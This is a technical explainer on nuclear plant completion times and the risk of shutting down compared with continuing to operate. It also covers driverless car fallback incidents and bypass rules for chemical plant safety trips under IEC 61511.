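| Treatment of the first ten days | Time left on 11 March | Added risk by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
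| Ignore them and start a new 4.7-day period | 4.7 days | 1.5×10⁻⁵ |
| Add their risk to the running total | 2.4 days | 10⁻⁵ |
| Apply the 4.7-day limit from 1 March | None | 4.9×10⁻⁶ |

Restarting the clock after each new failure is wrong because a series of failures could then extend the outage indefinitely. The NRC prevents this by comparing each recalculated limit with the time since the original failure. If more time than the new limit has already passed, the plant must begin to shut down. In comments on the draft guideline, NRC staff refer to the plant's "integrated risk", meaning a running total of risk. On that basis, the new limit is 12.4 days from 1 March, and the operators have 2.4 days left.

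The plant must recalculate before any planned change, such as taking another pump out for maintenance. After an unexpected failure, it has 12 hours to recalculate, or the ordinary completion time for the new condition if that is shorter. In the example, those 12 hours would use up about a tenth of the limit. The plant does not have to recalculate if a change lowers the risk and would only lengthen the deadline.

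### Uncertain models

The 20 days in the example depend on two frequencies that nobody can check by counting accidents, because core damage is too rare. The NRC nevertheless considers changes to completion times relatively insensitive to errors in the model, because the same errors affect both the normal frequency and the frequency during the outage, and because a longer outage means longer exposure to a familiar risk rather than a new one.

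Some errors in the model do not affect the deadline. If the model leaves out an accident that the missing component could not have prevented, the accident frequencies with and without the component are too low by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct, and so is the deadline. But if the model underestimates how often the grid fails, both frequencies can be too low by the same factor. If the true figures are three times as high, so is the difference, and a 20-day outage adds 3×10⁻⁵, not 10⁻⁵. Such an error does little harm when analysts compare two options, because it affects both of them. It matters much more when they compare the result with a fixed limit.

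The software can also introduce errors. To keep calculations manageable, analysts often discard combinations of failures whose probability falls below a cut-off. A combination may be rare only because it includes two components that each normally work 99 per cent of the time. When both are out of service, it becomes 10,000 times as likely. If the software has already discarded it, the calculated risk will be too low. The NRC therefore tells analysts to lower the cut-off and generate the combinations again if the out-of-service component appears only in combinations close to the cut-off.

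The NRC tells plants not to submit requests that rest only on calculated risk. Engineers must also show that several independent layers of protection remain, that the plant keeps adequate safety margins, and that it isn't relying too heavily on temporary procedures to make up for missing equipment. The NRC requires the review of independent layers mainly because no risk model can include a failure that nobody has thought of. The same reason supports the 30-day maximum and the ban on using a calculated time after a total loss of function, since both protect the public even if the calculated frequency is badly wrong.

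A later traveler, TSTF-591, tightens control of the models. In the NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, each plant's technical specifications must list the hazards that the calculation covers, such as floods, fires and earthquakes, and the approved approach for assessing each one. A plant needs the NRC's permission to change any of these approaches. Before using a newly developed method, it must put the method through peer review, resolve the reviewers' findings and report to the NRC. It does not have to wait for the NRC to respond, so the quality of a new method depends heavily on the peer reviewers.

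### Was it a coincidence?

The reason for an outage can matter as much as the equipment involved. A system might have two identical pumps, each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, with 15 per cent of failures disabling both. If mechanics take pump A out for planned maintenance, the chance that pump B will not work is still about 1 per cent. If they have just tested pump B successfully and the job is short, the chance is close to zero. But if pump A has broken down for an unknown reason, the chance that the same cause has disabled pump B is about 15 per cent.

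The effect on the deadline can be large. Suppose all the added risk in the 20-day example comes from the possibility that pump B will not work. A limit calculated correctly for planned maintenance would then be 15 times too long after a breakdown, and the correct limit would be about 32 hours.

Plants must therefore investigate whether a fault could also affect similar equipment. If they have not finished by the end of the ordinary completion time, the NRC lets them either include the higher chance of a common-cause failure in the calculation or take additional risk management actions that the calculation does not already count. These actions must support the remaining equipment that does the same job and, where practicable, reduce how often it is needed.

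The weak point of this rule is the option of taking extra actions, which lets a plant keep a deadline based on the assumption that pump B is as reliable as ever. Postponing work near the pump or avoiding activities that might disturb the grid will reduce the risk, but probably not by a factor of 15. Including the common cause in the calculation is safer while the fault is unexplained. Testing pump B is best, if a test would reveal the fault.

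### Using the whole allowance

Operators can easily come to plan on using the time they are allowed. If they know they may run a plant for 20 days without a cooling train, they have less reason to keep spare parts in stock or pay mechanics to work at weekends. They can also use the time for maintenance that they would otherwise do while the reactor was stopped for refuelling. This maintenance is often the reason they request a longer completion time, and the NRC considers it a legitimate reason.

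The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.177 already allow for this in part, because the test for a single outage assumes that the plant uses all the time available. A calculated completion time permits much more risk, since each outage may add as much as 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. If the example plant used the full amount twice in a year, it would double its yearly risk of core damage without missing a deadline.

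Longer outages are also more likely to overlap. If two safeguards are each out of service for 10 days a year at random times, both will be out for an average of about 6.6 hours a year. Doubling each safeguard's time out of service to 20 days quadruples the overlap to about 26 hours. The overlap adds little to the average risk over the year, but the plant may be in great danger during those hours. Under the NRC's guide, plants must therefore identify the most dangerous combinations in advance and restrict them. They must also check their condition before and during maintenance, because nobody can list every combination.

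The main protection against repeated outages is NEI 06-09's requirement that plants periodically add up the risk from running beyond the ordinary deadlines and compare it with the yearly limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Separate maintenance rules require plants to track how reliable their equipment is. If a component performs badly after the NRC has extended its completion time, the NRC suggests that the plant might shorten the time again.

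These reviews can correct a bad habit, but only after the plant has taken the risks. A yearly budget that each outage drew down would give managers a stronger reason to finish repairs early, because time saved in March would still be available in October. It could also force a shutdown over a minor fault late in the year if earlier repairs had used up the budget. Limiting each outage and reviewing the total afterwards avoids this problem, but it works only if somebody acts on the review.

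### Adoption

In 2007 the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, became the first to use calculated completion times. Progress was slow at first, and in November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of Revision 1 of TSTF-505 because its staff had found problems while reviewing plants' applications. The industry submitted Revision 2 in July 2018, and the NRC approved it.

Many US plants have since adopted the voluntary programme, and others, such as Davis-Besse, are still joining. Fixed completion times still apply at plants without the programme, and at participating plants for any condition that the licence does not include in it.

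## When is stopping more dangerous than continuing?

A calculated completion time measures only the risk of continuing to run with broken equipment. When the time expires, the reactor must shut down, as if shutting down carried no risk. That assumption is often close enough, but it can be badly wrong when the plant needs the broken equipment to shut down.

### Why a shutdown can call on the broken equipment

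At full power, a reactor's normal steam cycle removes its heat. Steam drives a turbine and condenses, and pumps return the water. The emergency cooling systems are mostly idle, so a broken one matters only when something else goes wrong, such as a grid failure. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, estimate the chance of such a disturbance during an average repair at less than 1 per cent.

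A reactor that keeps running has only a small chance of needing its residual heat removal system, but a deliberate shutdown can make that need nearly certain. As the steam pressure falls, the turbine's condenser can no longer remove the reactor's heat, and the operators normally switch to the residual heat removal system, which pumps reactor water through coolers. If that system is out of service, they have to rely on whatever alternatives the plant has.

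Changing the plant's operating state can also disrupt equipment that was running well. *Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures* (Mankamo, Kim and colleagues) gives the example of a hidden fault in the feedwater controls that does no harm at a steady flow but trips the pumps when the flow is reduced. Disconnecting the plant can also disturb the grid.

Transition risk is the chance that moving from normal operation to a stopped state causes an accident. Most of this risk comes in the first hours. Afterwards the fuel gives off less and less heat, so operators have longer to recover if something else fails. Stopping is therefore still the better choice for a long repair.

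### The break-even repair time

Suppose a repair takes t hours whether or not the plant stops. Let R be the transition risk, c the added risk per hour of continuing and s the added risk per hour of being stopped. Continuing adds c × t, and stopping adds R + s × t. Continuing is safer if ct < R + st, or (c − s)t < R. When c is greater than s, this gives

**t < R / (c − s)**

If R = 1.2×10⁻⁶, c = 2×10⁻⁸ and s = 0.5×10⁻⁸, the limit is R ÷ (c − s) = 1.2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 1.5×10⁻⁸ = 80 hours. If c is no greater than s, stopping never reduces the total risk, however long the repair takes.

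| Length of repair | Added risk of continuing | Added risk of stopping at once |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.8×10⁻⁶ | 1.4×10⁻⁶ |
| 80 hours | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 1.6×10⁻⁶ |
| 120 hours | 2.4×10⁻⁶ | 1.8×10⁻⁶ |

Continuing for a while and then stopping can be riskier than either stopping at once or running until the repair is done. Suppose the repair needs 100 hours and the rules allow 72. Operators who run for 72 hours and then stop add a risk of 1.44×10⁻⁶ at power, 1.2×10⁻⁶ in the transition and 0.14×10⁻⁶ while stopped, or about 2.8×10⁻⁶ in total. Stopping at once would have added 1.7×10⁻⁶, and running until the end of the repair 2.0×10⁻⁶. An ordinary completion time encourages operators to run and then stop, but Mankamo and colleagues advise against it. They argue that if a shutdown is clearly coming, it should start as soon as possible.

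The formula treats the risk while the system is stopped as constant, although that risk falls with time. It also doesn't account for the fact that a repair may take longer during a shutdown because the staff are busy with the shutdown.

### Two cooling systems at Grand Gulf

Mankamo, Kim and Samanta made this comparison in detail for the NRC, using Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi. They applied a method Mankamo had developed in Finland to the residual heat removal system and the standby service water system, which carries the heat away from it. Service water also cools the emergency diesel generators and several emergency pumps, so losing it disables them too.

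They estimated what might fail, and how long operators would have to recover, at each stage from full power to cold shutdown. They then compared two responses to a fault. Operators could stay at power and give priority to the repair, or start a shutdown at once and make the repair in cold shutdown. The calculations assumed that tests had shown that the remaining trains worked. The two middle columns below give the chance of core damage over an average repair of about half a day.

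| Trains out of service | Core damage frequency at power, per year | Chance if the plant continues | Chance if it shuts down | Break-even repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of residual heat removal | 2.2×10⁻⁶ | 2.7×10⁻⁹ | 5.3×10⁻⁹ | 2 days |
| Two of residual heat removal | 3.6×10⁻⁶ | 6.1×10⁻⁹ | 4.2×10⁻⁸ | 6 days |
| One of service water | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 2.3×10⁻⁸ | 5.7×10⁻⁸ | 3 days |
| Two of service water | 3.3×10⁻⁴ | 4.5×10⁻⁷ | 9.6×10⁻⁷ | 3 days |
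| All three of service water | 7.4×10⁻³ | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁵ | 14 days |

The normal core damage frequency was 2.1×10⁻⁶ per year. Shutting down was two to seven times riskier than continuing to operate in every row of the table. The plant's rules still required an immediate shutdown if it lost all three service water trains, or the two that also serve residual heat removal.

The break-even time is a poor guide to how dangerous a fault is. It is three days whether one or two service water trains are lost, although losing two is about twenty times as dangerous. The missing equipment raises both the risk of continuing and the transition risk, so their ratio hardly changes. With all three trains lost, the diesel generators have no cooling, and a grid failure would be extremely dangerous whether the reactor was running or stopped. Stopping therefore helps little for many days. Continuing is the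 less dangerous choice, but running for the full 14 days in this state would carry a chance of core damage of nearly 3 in 10,000, about 28 times the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a calculated completion time.

For service water, Mankamo and colleagues concede that the difference in risk between shutting down and continuing may be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Their model left out fires and floods, which may threaten a running plant more than a stopped one, and some valve-setting errors that are more likely during a shutdown. These omissions bias the comparison in opposite directions, and a large effect from either could easily change a ratio of two or three. The results are good evidence that immediate shutdown is not obviously safer, but weaker evidence that continuing is safer.

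Testing the other trains matters more than the choice in the table. When one service water train fails, the study gives a 90.3 per cent chance that the other two work, 7.9 per cent that one more has failed and 1.8 per cent that both have. Weighting the frequencies in the table by these chances gives about 1.8×10⁻⁴ a year, roughly twelve times the figure for a single failure with the others tested. More than three-quarters of that risk comes from the 1.8 per cent chance that no train works. The study therefore recommended testing the others by the end of the first day if the repair was not finished, preferably by a diagnostic check, since a full test can damage a pump or distract the repair crew.

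### Auxiliary feedwater at four plants

A later Brookhaven study found a much stronger case against shutdown. In pressurised-water reactors, auxiliary feedwater pumps supply water to the steam generators when the main supply stops. Without that water, the reactor loses its usual way of shedding heat after a shutdown. Mankamo and colleagues examined three operating plants and one newer design, System 80+. They assumed a 24-hour repair and divided the shutdown into three hours of power reduction, five hours of hot standby and then hot shutdown. The table shows how many times riskier it was to shut down than to continue.

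| Pumps out of service | Surry 1 | San Onofre 3 | Sequoyah 1 | System 80+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One motor-driven | 7.8 | 17 | 19 | 296 |
| Two motor-driven | 5.6 | 18 | 23 | 147 |
| Two motor-driven, one steam-driven | 4.2 | 18 | 23 | 49 |

Surry's ratios are probably lower because it normally uses its main feedwater pumps for a controlled shutdown and keeps the auxiliary pumps in reserve. System 80+ has four auxiliary pumps instead of three, so losing one raises the risk of continuing by a factor of only 1.7. Its ratio of almost 300 reflects the low risk of continuing as well as the high risk of stopping.

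If shutting down is 23 times as risky as continuing over the first day, continuing at a constant risk would take at least 23 days to accumulate as much risk. In most cases the difference was larger than the usual uncertainty in such estimates, which makes this better evidence than the Grand Gulf results. Mankamo and colleagues still suggested allowing only a short period, such as 24 hours, to restore one pump, and shutting down early if the repair would take long. With all three pumps lost, the core damage frequency at power was 230 to 880 times its normal value at the operating plants.

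### Generic Issue 59

The NRC had considered the question a decade before the Grand Gulf study. In February 1982 the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost its high-pressure injection pumps, and the rules called for a fairly rapid shutdown that would have needed those pumps. NRC regional staff asked whether such rules could force a plant into a less safe condition. The agency's file on the question, *Issue 59*, includes a trial calculation for a boiling-water reactor that has lost two high-pressure cooling systems.

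The calculation depends on how likely the plant is to lose its main feedwater, which would require the missing systems. The analysts put the chance of this during a shutdown at 0.0025. At power, feedwater failed 0.58 times a year, which gives a chance of 0.0016 over one day. The estimated core-melt frequency was 3.5×10⁻⁶ a year for an immediate shutdown and 2.2×10⁻⁶ for continuing through a one-day outage. The analysts later divided both by 30 because they thought the method exaggerated severe accidents. Continuing was still slightly better for an outage of a day and a half, but worse for one of two days. The break-even time is 0.0025 ÷ 0.58 of a year, or about 38 hours.

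Even this modest result depends on rounding. The 0.0025 is based on 0.07 feedwater disturbances a year spread over 12 shutdowns, or about 0.006 per shutdown, which the analysts rounded up to "about 0.01". With the unrounded number, the chance of losing feedwater during a shutdown falls to 0.0015 and the break-even time to about 22 hours, so shutting down would have been slightly safer for the one-day outage. The calculation also assumed no risk while the plant was shut down, which favours shutdown. The NRC stressed how sensitive the answer was to the assumptions.

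The agency did not write a new rule. It reasoned that section 50.54(x), which lets a crew depart from its licence in an emergency, already addressed much of the safety concern. It passed the rest to a project for improving technical specifications, and in 2011 its staff confirmed they would not pursue the issue. They had noted that a longer deadline would not solve a case like McGuire's, because the repair might still fail and the plant would then have to shut down without the pumps. That is a fair point, but under the emergency rule a crew that has just lost important equipment has to compare the risks of shutting down and continuing, which is very hard. The Brookhaven studies suggest doing this analysis beforehand for the systems where the answer is likely to be surprising.

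### When nobody knows how long the repair will take

A repair estimate is often only a guess. Suppose that the repair in the 80-hour example has a 90 per cent chance of taking 20 hours and a 10 per cent chance of taking 400 hours if the plant must order a part. The average is 58 hours, so continuing looks better than stopping. But operators can do better than committing to either by continuing at first and stopping if they learn that the repair needs the part.

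| Policy | Expected added risk |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | 1.49×10⁻⁶ |
| Continue until the repair is finished | 1.16×10⁻⁶ |
| Continue for 72 hours, then stop if the fault remains | 0.79×10⁻⁶ |
| Continue for 20 hours, then stop if the fault remains | 0.71×10⁻⁶ |
| Diagnose immediately and stop only for the long repair | 0.68×10⁻⁶ |

If the repair has not succeeded after 20 hours, the crew knows that it will take another 380, far longer than the break-even time. Waiting until the 72nd hour only adds risk. Ideally, the crew would know on arrival which repair is needed, but diagnosis takes some time.

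If a repair is equally likely to succeed in any hour, however long it has already taken, waiting does not change the expected time remaining. The plant should then continue if the average repair is shorter than the break-even time and stop at once if it is longer. A deadline partway through the repair serves no purpose here, but it helps when a long delay is a sign of a difficult fault.

Mankamo and colleagues recommended that if two or three service water trains failed at Grand Gulf, the plant would have two days to restore one of them. At the end of the first day, the staff would judge whether they could do so by the end of the second. If not, they would start the shutdown immediately and reach cold shutdown within 12 hours instead of the usual 36.

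*Risk-Based Evaluation of Allowed Outage Times (AOTs) Considering Risk of Shutdown*, by Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, calculates that when two trains have failed, the same two-day limit gives a 94.9 per cent chance of a successful repair, a 4.5 per cent chance that time runs out, and a 0.6 per cent chance that some other event forces a shutdown first. These figures assume that crews close to a deadline can halve the repair time, for example by postponing other work and cutting paperwork. The assumption is based on experience with diesel generators in Finland and Sweden. A deadline that is too short may instead lead to a hasty, bad repair.

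### Stopping at hot shutdown

A plant can also reduce transition risk by stopping at hot shutdown instead of continuing to cold shutdown. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the water is still hot enough to make steam. The BWR Owners' Group's *Technical Justification to Support Risk-Informed Modification to Selected Required Action End States* (2000) argued that boiling-water reactors should often stay in hot shutdown during repairs. The steam can drive emergency pumps that do not work in cold shutdown, and the normal condenser can keep removing heat. Operators also avoid switching to the shutdown cooling system, a step during which human error had often caused plants to lose cooling or water.

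The NRC and nuclear plant owners recognised only in the late 1980s and early 1990s that they had been wrong to treat cold shutdown as the safest condition, according to the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specifications* (2006). Most of the rules had rested on that belief. The notice let boiling-water reactors adopt hot shutdown as the required end state for selected faults, mostly the loss of a single train. A plant must still leave power operation when the repair deadline expires. It must also assess and manage the risk, and may stay in hot shutdown under this permission for no more than seven days. LaSalle County Station in Illinois applied to adopt the change in October 2006, and the NRC amended its licences.

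The Grand Gulf study reached a different conclusion for the loss of two service water trains. Hot shutdown was the worst state to stay in, with a core damage frequency about twice that of cold shutdown. About 80 per cent of the risk of changing state came from reducing power to hot shutdown, so stopping there avoided only the other 20 per cent. Grand Gulf also had another heat removal system that worked only at low pressure. The two findings are compatible because they concern different faults. Hot shutdown is attractive while the plant can still rely on its steam-driven pumps and their support systems. The BWR Owners' Group itself lists inoperable steam-driven systems and a loss of control over the reactor's pressure as reasons to move to cold shutdown. But its calculations used a model of one typical plant, and it applied the conclusions to every generation of boiling-water reactor from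 the second to the sixth, so an unusual plant needs its own check.

### Driverless cars

Stopping a driverless car can be dangerous, even though it seems much easier than stopping a reactor because a stationary car produces no decay heat. The car's fallback is called the minimal risk condition, which the engineering association SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Two incidents in San Francisco show that the danger can come from reaching this state or from staying in it.

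On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching almost 8 miles per hour. In its recall notice that November, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

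The car had already stopped, so the choice was between staying in the lane and pulling over, much like the choice between hot and cold shutdown in a reactor. Pulling over removes most of the risk of another collision, but only if the path is clear, and checking that relied on the perception system that had just misclassified the crash. The move therefore depended on the function that had failed, as it does when a reactor needs its broken pumps to shut down. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after a similar crash. The company had estimated that the old software might cause a comparable serious accident once in 10 million to 100 million miles, but a single accident is too little evidence to test that estimate.

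The second incident was a large power cut on 20 December 2025, which put out traffic lights across much of the city. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped in the road, some at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and said it would supply the cars with information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

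One car waiting a few seconds for remote advice adds very little risk. When a power cut makes many cars wait together, they can block junctions and delay ambulances, so the hourly risk of being stopped depends on how many others have stopped. Such a mass stoppage is also a common-cause failure, because the power cut both created the demand for remote help and used up the capacity to provide it. Waymo's count of successful crossings shows that its cars could usually handle a dark traffic signal, but not how much risk the stalled cars created.

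A better rule would be for a car to stop promptly where it is if it no longer has the information it needs to move, and to move out of the way once a person or a working sensor has confirmed that the path is clear. Neither incident shows that a car should keep driving without that information. California has since passed a law, Assembly Bill 1777 (2024), that lets emergency officials send a driverless car company a message marking out an area. From July 2026, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

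### Who estimates the transition risk?

People who profit from continuing have a reason to exaggerate the danger of stopping. The BWR Owners' Group expected each avoided cold shutdown to save 8 to 16 hours, worth about $250,000 to $750,000, and listed this saving as a benefit alongside improved safety. A form in the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) lists the benefit of the change for one family of reactors simply as "Shortens Outages". In its file on Issue 59, the NRC estimated that avoiding one day of shutdown over each plant's lifetime would save the industry $40 million.

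The break-even limit is easy to inflate. It is proportional to R, so an operator who doubles the estimated transition risk in the 80-hour example gets 160 hours. Underestimating the risk of continuing also lengthens the limit. If c is really 4×10⁻⁸ an hour instead of 2×10⁻⁸, the correct limit is 34 hours rather than 80. An optimistic repair estimate can make even a strict limit look easy to meet.

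This is a good reason to distrust an operator's own calculation, but it does not discredit the evidence, because the Brookhaven studies were done for the regulator, although Grand Gulf's staff supplied information about the plant. A better response is to have the estimate made by people who do not have to decide whether to lose a day's revenue. Independent analysts can work out the limit before a fault occurs, and the regulator can approve it along with the assumptions. R is also easier to check than the chance of core damage, because controlled shutdowns are fairly common. A plant can record how often they cause a loss of feedwater or grid power and compare the results with the model.

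A fixed maximum helps here, as it does with calculated completion times. The industry asked the NRC to describe the seven days in hot shutdown as a practical expectation instead of a restriction, and the agency refused. It later found that plants starting up might use the new end state to enter hot shutdown with broken equipment without first assessing the risk. The revised version that the NRC (2011) made available to plants forbids them to use the provision that would have allowed this.

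Mankamo and colleagues noticed that if rules simply followed the break-even times, a plant could get more time for three failures than for one, and managers who were running out of time might declare another train inoperable to get more. Their recommendations therefore never allow more time for more failures. They allow three days when one service water train is lost and two days when three are lost, even though the calculated break-even time for three is 14 days. They also opposed extensions near the end of the two days, since a plant that asks for more time and then has to shut down anyway takes on the risks of both continued operation and shutdown.

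## When may a safeguard be bypassed, and what must replace it?

Chemical plants and refineries do not usually have a regulator-approved table of deadlines like the one in a reactor's technical specifications. The main international standard for their automatic trips, IEC 61511, requires each company to work out its own terms for every bypass. The company can fit those terms to the hazard, but it also decides whether its own bypasses are acceptable. The clauses on bypasses do not set a time limit in hours or a figure for how much protection the substitute must provide.

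### The rules in IEC 61511

The standard, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic units and valves that carry out trips. The second edition of its main part, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, is still current. The IEC included this version in the full set of the standard issued in February 2026 (IEC, 2026), and its catalogue entry gives a stability date of 2028 (IEC, 2017).

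The second edition tightened the rules on bypasses. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, lists two clauses as new. One requires companies to define a maximum bypass time, and the other requires compensating measures whenever a trip is bypassed for repair or testing. Clause 16.2 adds conditions for day-to-day operation, many of which Elliott quotes in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* The table applies the rules to the invented reactor, whose technicians need to replace the logic unit of the high-pressure trip while the reactor runs.

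| Requirement | Clauses | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 16.2.4 | Engineers check that the remaining and substitute protection is adequate for every demand the trip handles |
| Compensating measures | 11.8.5, 16.2.3 | A second operator watches the pressure and closes the feed at 8 bar |
| Operating limits | 16.2.3 | The feed rate stays below a set value |
| Maximum duration | 11.8.4, 16.2.3 | Eight hours |
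| Authorisation | 16.2.7, 11.7.2.3 | A manager signs, and only the shift supervisor holds the bypass key |
| Visible status | 16.2.7, 11.7.2.4 | The bypass appears in a log and on the control panel |
| Removal | 16.2.3 | Technicians test the new unit and check the pressure before turning the key back |

Compensating measures have to be planned and documented, so it is not enough for a supervisor to ask the control room to watch the pressure. The engineering website Instrumentation Tools also quotes a rule that a bypass must leave alarms and manual shutdown working. A well-designed bypass therefore blocks only the signal that would close the feed valve, so operators can still see the pressure and stop the feed by hand.

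Engineers can also defeat a trip by "forcing", or using the programming software to hold a value fixed. If they force a sensor's reading to 5 bar, the logic unit treats the pressure as 5 bar, whatever the actual pressure in the vessel. Clause 11.8.6 forbids forcing as a way of running the plant. Maintenance staff may use it under written procedures and access controls, and the system must announce it or sound an alarm. Without that warning, a forgotten forced value would be an unrevealed outage, and a screen fed by the same value could show a normal pressure.

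Some plants need a bypass to start. For example, a trip that stops a pump when the flow is low would prevent the pump from starting. Such bypasses are easy to treat as routine. Operators had bypassed safety interlocks during the start-up that ended in the fatal Bayer CropScience explosion of 2008.

Removing a bypass can also be dangerous, because the trip will act at once if the pressure is already above 8 bar when the supervisor turns the key back. Elliott, who works for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, presents software that blocks the removal in this situation as a way to prevent accidental stops. But the reactor most needs its trip when the pressure is above 8 bar, so blocking the removal is safe only if the operators' first response is to stop the feed by hand.

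The standard also does not specify what to do if the maximum time runs out before the repair is finished. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the US version of the standard since 1994, calls this the unspoken part of clause 11.8.4. Reactor rules specify the next step, normally a shutdown. A company whose bypass procedure omits this step will have to decide under pressure, with the repair unfinished and the plant still earning money.

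### Ignoring one sensor of three

Sometimes only part of the trip needs work. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the US industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), recommends that companies build in enough redundancy for staff to repair one device without disabling the whole function. If a technician removes one of the reactor's three pressure sensors, the logic unit can ignore that sensor or count it as a vote to trip.

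To compare the two, suppose each sensor has a dangerous hidden failure rate λ of 0.02 a year, technicians test all three every year (T = 1), and the sensors fail independently. The chance that a given sensor has failed by time t after a test is about λt. Over the year, t averages T/2 and t² averages T²/3.

- **All three in use.** The trip fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance at time t is about 3(λt)², and the yearly average is (λT)² = 4×10⁻⁴.
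- **Third sensor ignored.** Both remaining sensors must read high, so the trip fails if either has failed. The chance is about 2λt, and the average is λT = 2×10⁻².
- **Third sensor counted as a vote to trip.** One more high reading is enough, so the trip fails only if both remaining sensors have failed. The chance is (λt)², and the average is (λT)²/3 = 1.3×10⁻⁴.

Ignoring the third sensor makes a missed demand fifty times as likely as in normal operation. A miss is then twice as likely as with a single sensor, which would fail on 1 per cent of demands, because both remaining sensors must work. Counting the third sensor as a vote to trip makes a missed demand a third as likely as in normal operation.

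The drawback is that one false high reading will now stop the reactor. If each sensor gives a false high reading once in 20 years, the two remaining sensors will cause a false stop about once in ten years, or a chance of roughly 1 in 1,200 during a three-day repair. That risk is acceptable for most short repairs, but less so where an abrupt stop is itself dangerous.

Common-cause failures make these differences smaller. If 15 per cent of sensor failures disable all the sensors at once, the three figures become about 1.8×10⁻³ in normal operation, 1.9×10⁻² with the third sensor ignored, and 1.6×10⁻³ with it counted as a vote to trip. Ignoring the sensor is then ten times as bad as normal instead of fifty, and counting it as a vote to trip is hardly better than normal.

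The trip's reliability also depends on parts other than the sensors. If the feed valve sticks on one demand in a hundred, the trip as a whole fails on about 1 per cent of demands in normal operation and 3 per cent with one sensor ignored. If the company ignores one sensor, testing the other two just before the repair cuts the average chance that either has failed to only about 1.6×10⁻⁴ over the next three days, assuming that the test finds every fault.

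### Bypassing the whole trip

While the logic unit is out, no vote among the sensors can close the valve. Suppose the trip faces 0.1 demands a year and nothing behind it would prevent an accident. If the bypass lasts 72 hours and nobody provides a substitute, the chance of an accident is

**0.1 × 72 / 8,760 = 8.2×10⁻⁴**

If a trip faces 0.1 demands a year and fails once in 100 demands, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year. Three days without the trip therefore carry about as much risk as ten months with it.

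In general, an unprotected bypass adds a full year's normal risk once it has lasted for a fraction of the year equal to the trip's probability of failure on demand. That is 3.65 days for a trip that fails once in 100 demands, and less than nine hours for one that fails once in 1,000. Companies install the most reliable trips against their worst hazards, so an unprotected bypass adds a year's normal risk soonest where the hazard is worst.

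*Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) allows a bypass roughly twice as long. It treats reliability figures as rough orders of magnitude, so a trip rated at 0.01 keeps that rating until its average probability of failure passes about 0.03. The difference of 0.02 means the trip may be bypassed without a substitute for 0.02 of a year, or about seven days.

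| Rated probability of failure on demand | Bypass that adds one year's normal risk | Bridges's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.5 days | 73 days |
| 0.01 | 3.65 days | 7.3 days |
| 0.001 | 8.8 hours | 17.5 hours |

This rule is simple and gives the right priority to the most reliable trips. But the rounding margin exists because nobody knows a trip's true reliability. If a trip rated at 0.01 actually fails on 3 per cent of demands, the whole margin is gone before anyone bypasses it. Bridges also applies the same limits to any demand rate up to one a year. At that rate, there is a 2 per cent chance that a demand will occur during a 7.3-day bypass, with no protection. Few companies would accept that risk if the result could be a burst vessel. His figures make more sense as an upper limit than as a routine allowance.

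Marszal takes the time limit from the plant's reliability calculation, which already assumes a repair time. The assumed time is often 72 hours, which he attributes to staffing, since something that breaks at 5.30 on a Friday afternoon can wait for the day shift on Monday.

Using the assumed repair time keeps the plant consistent with its own calculation, but that calculation barely limits how long the bypass can last. Because the reactor's trip breaks down only once in 25 years, three-day repairs add 3.3×10⁻⁴ to its average probability of failure. A two-week wait would add 1.5×10⁻³, which is still small compared with 0.01. These figures are low because the calculation multiplies the length of an outage by the small chance of having one. Once the trip has broken, that chance is 1, and the company needs to know the risk over the next three days.

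### A person in place of the trip

The best substitute is another device that does the same job. Where there isn't one, Marszal says, companies generally replace the trip with a person. People fail more often than automatic systems, and *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, ranks using a person last, after shutting down the affected equipment, installing an engineered replacement and banning risky work nearby.

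A person replacing a trip needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and needs enough time to do it. Suppose the reactor's pressure takes four minutes to rise from 8 bar to a dangerous level. If the operator needs 30 seconds to notice, a minute to make sure the reading is real and three minutes to walk to a hand valve, the vessel is in danger before the valve closes. A remote switch within reach would solve this. So might an instruction to act at 7 bar, if the pressure does not often reach 7 bar in normal operation. If neither gives enough time, the operator should not be counted as a safeguard, however alert they are.

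The substitute must also be someone other than the operator who answers the 6-bar alarm, and must have a separate gauge and alarm, because the trip is needed only after that operator has failed.

IEC 61511 limits the credit for an operator's response mainly by limiting the credit for the alarm. Derbyshire explains that an ordinary process control system, one not built to the standard's requirements, can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. An operator who relies on an alarm from that system cannot be more reliable than the alarm, so analysts must assume that the operator misses at least one demand in ten. HSE also treats one in ten as typical.

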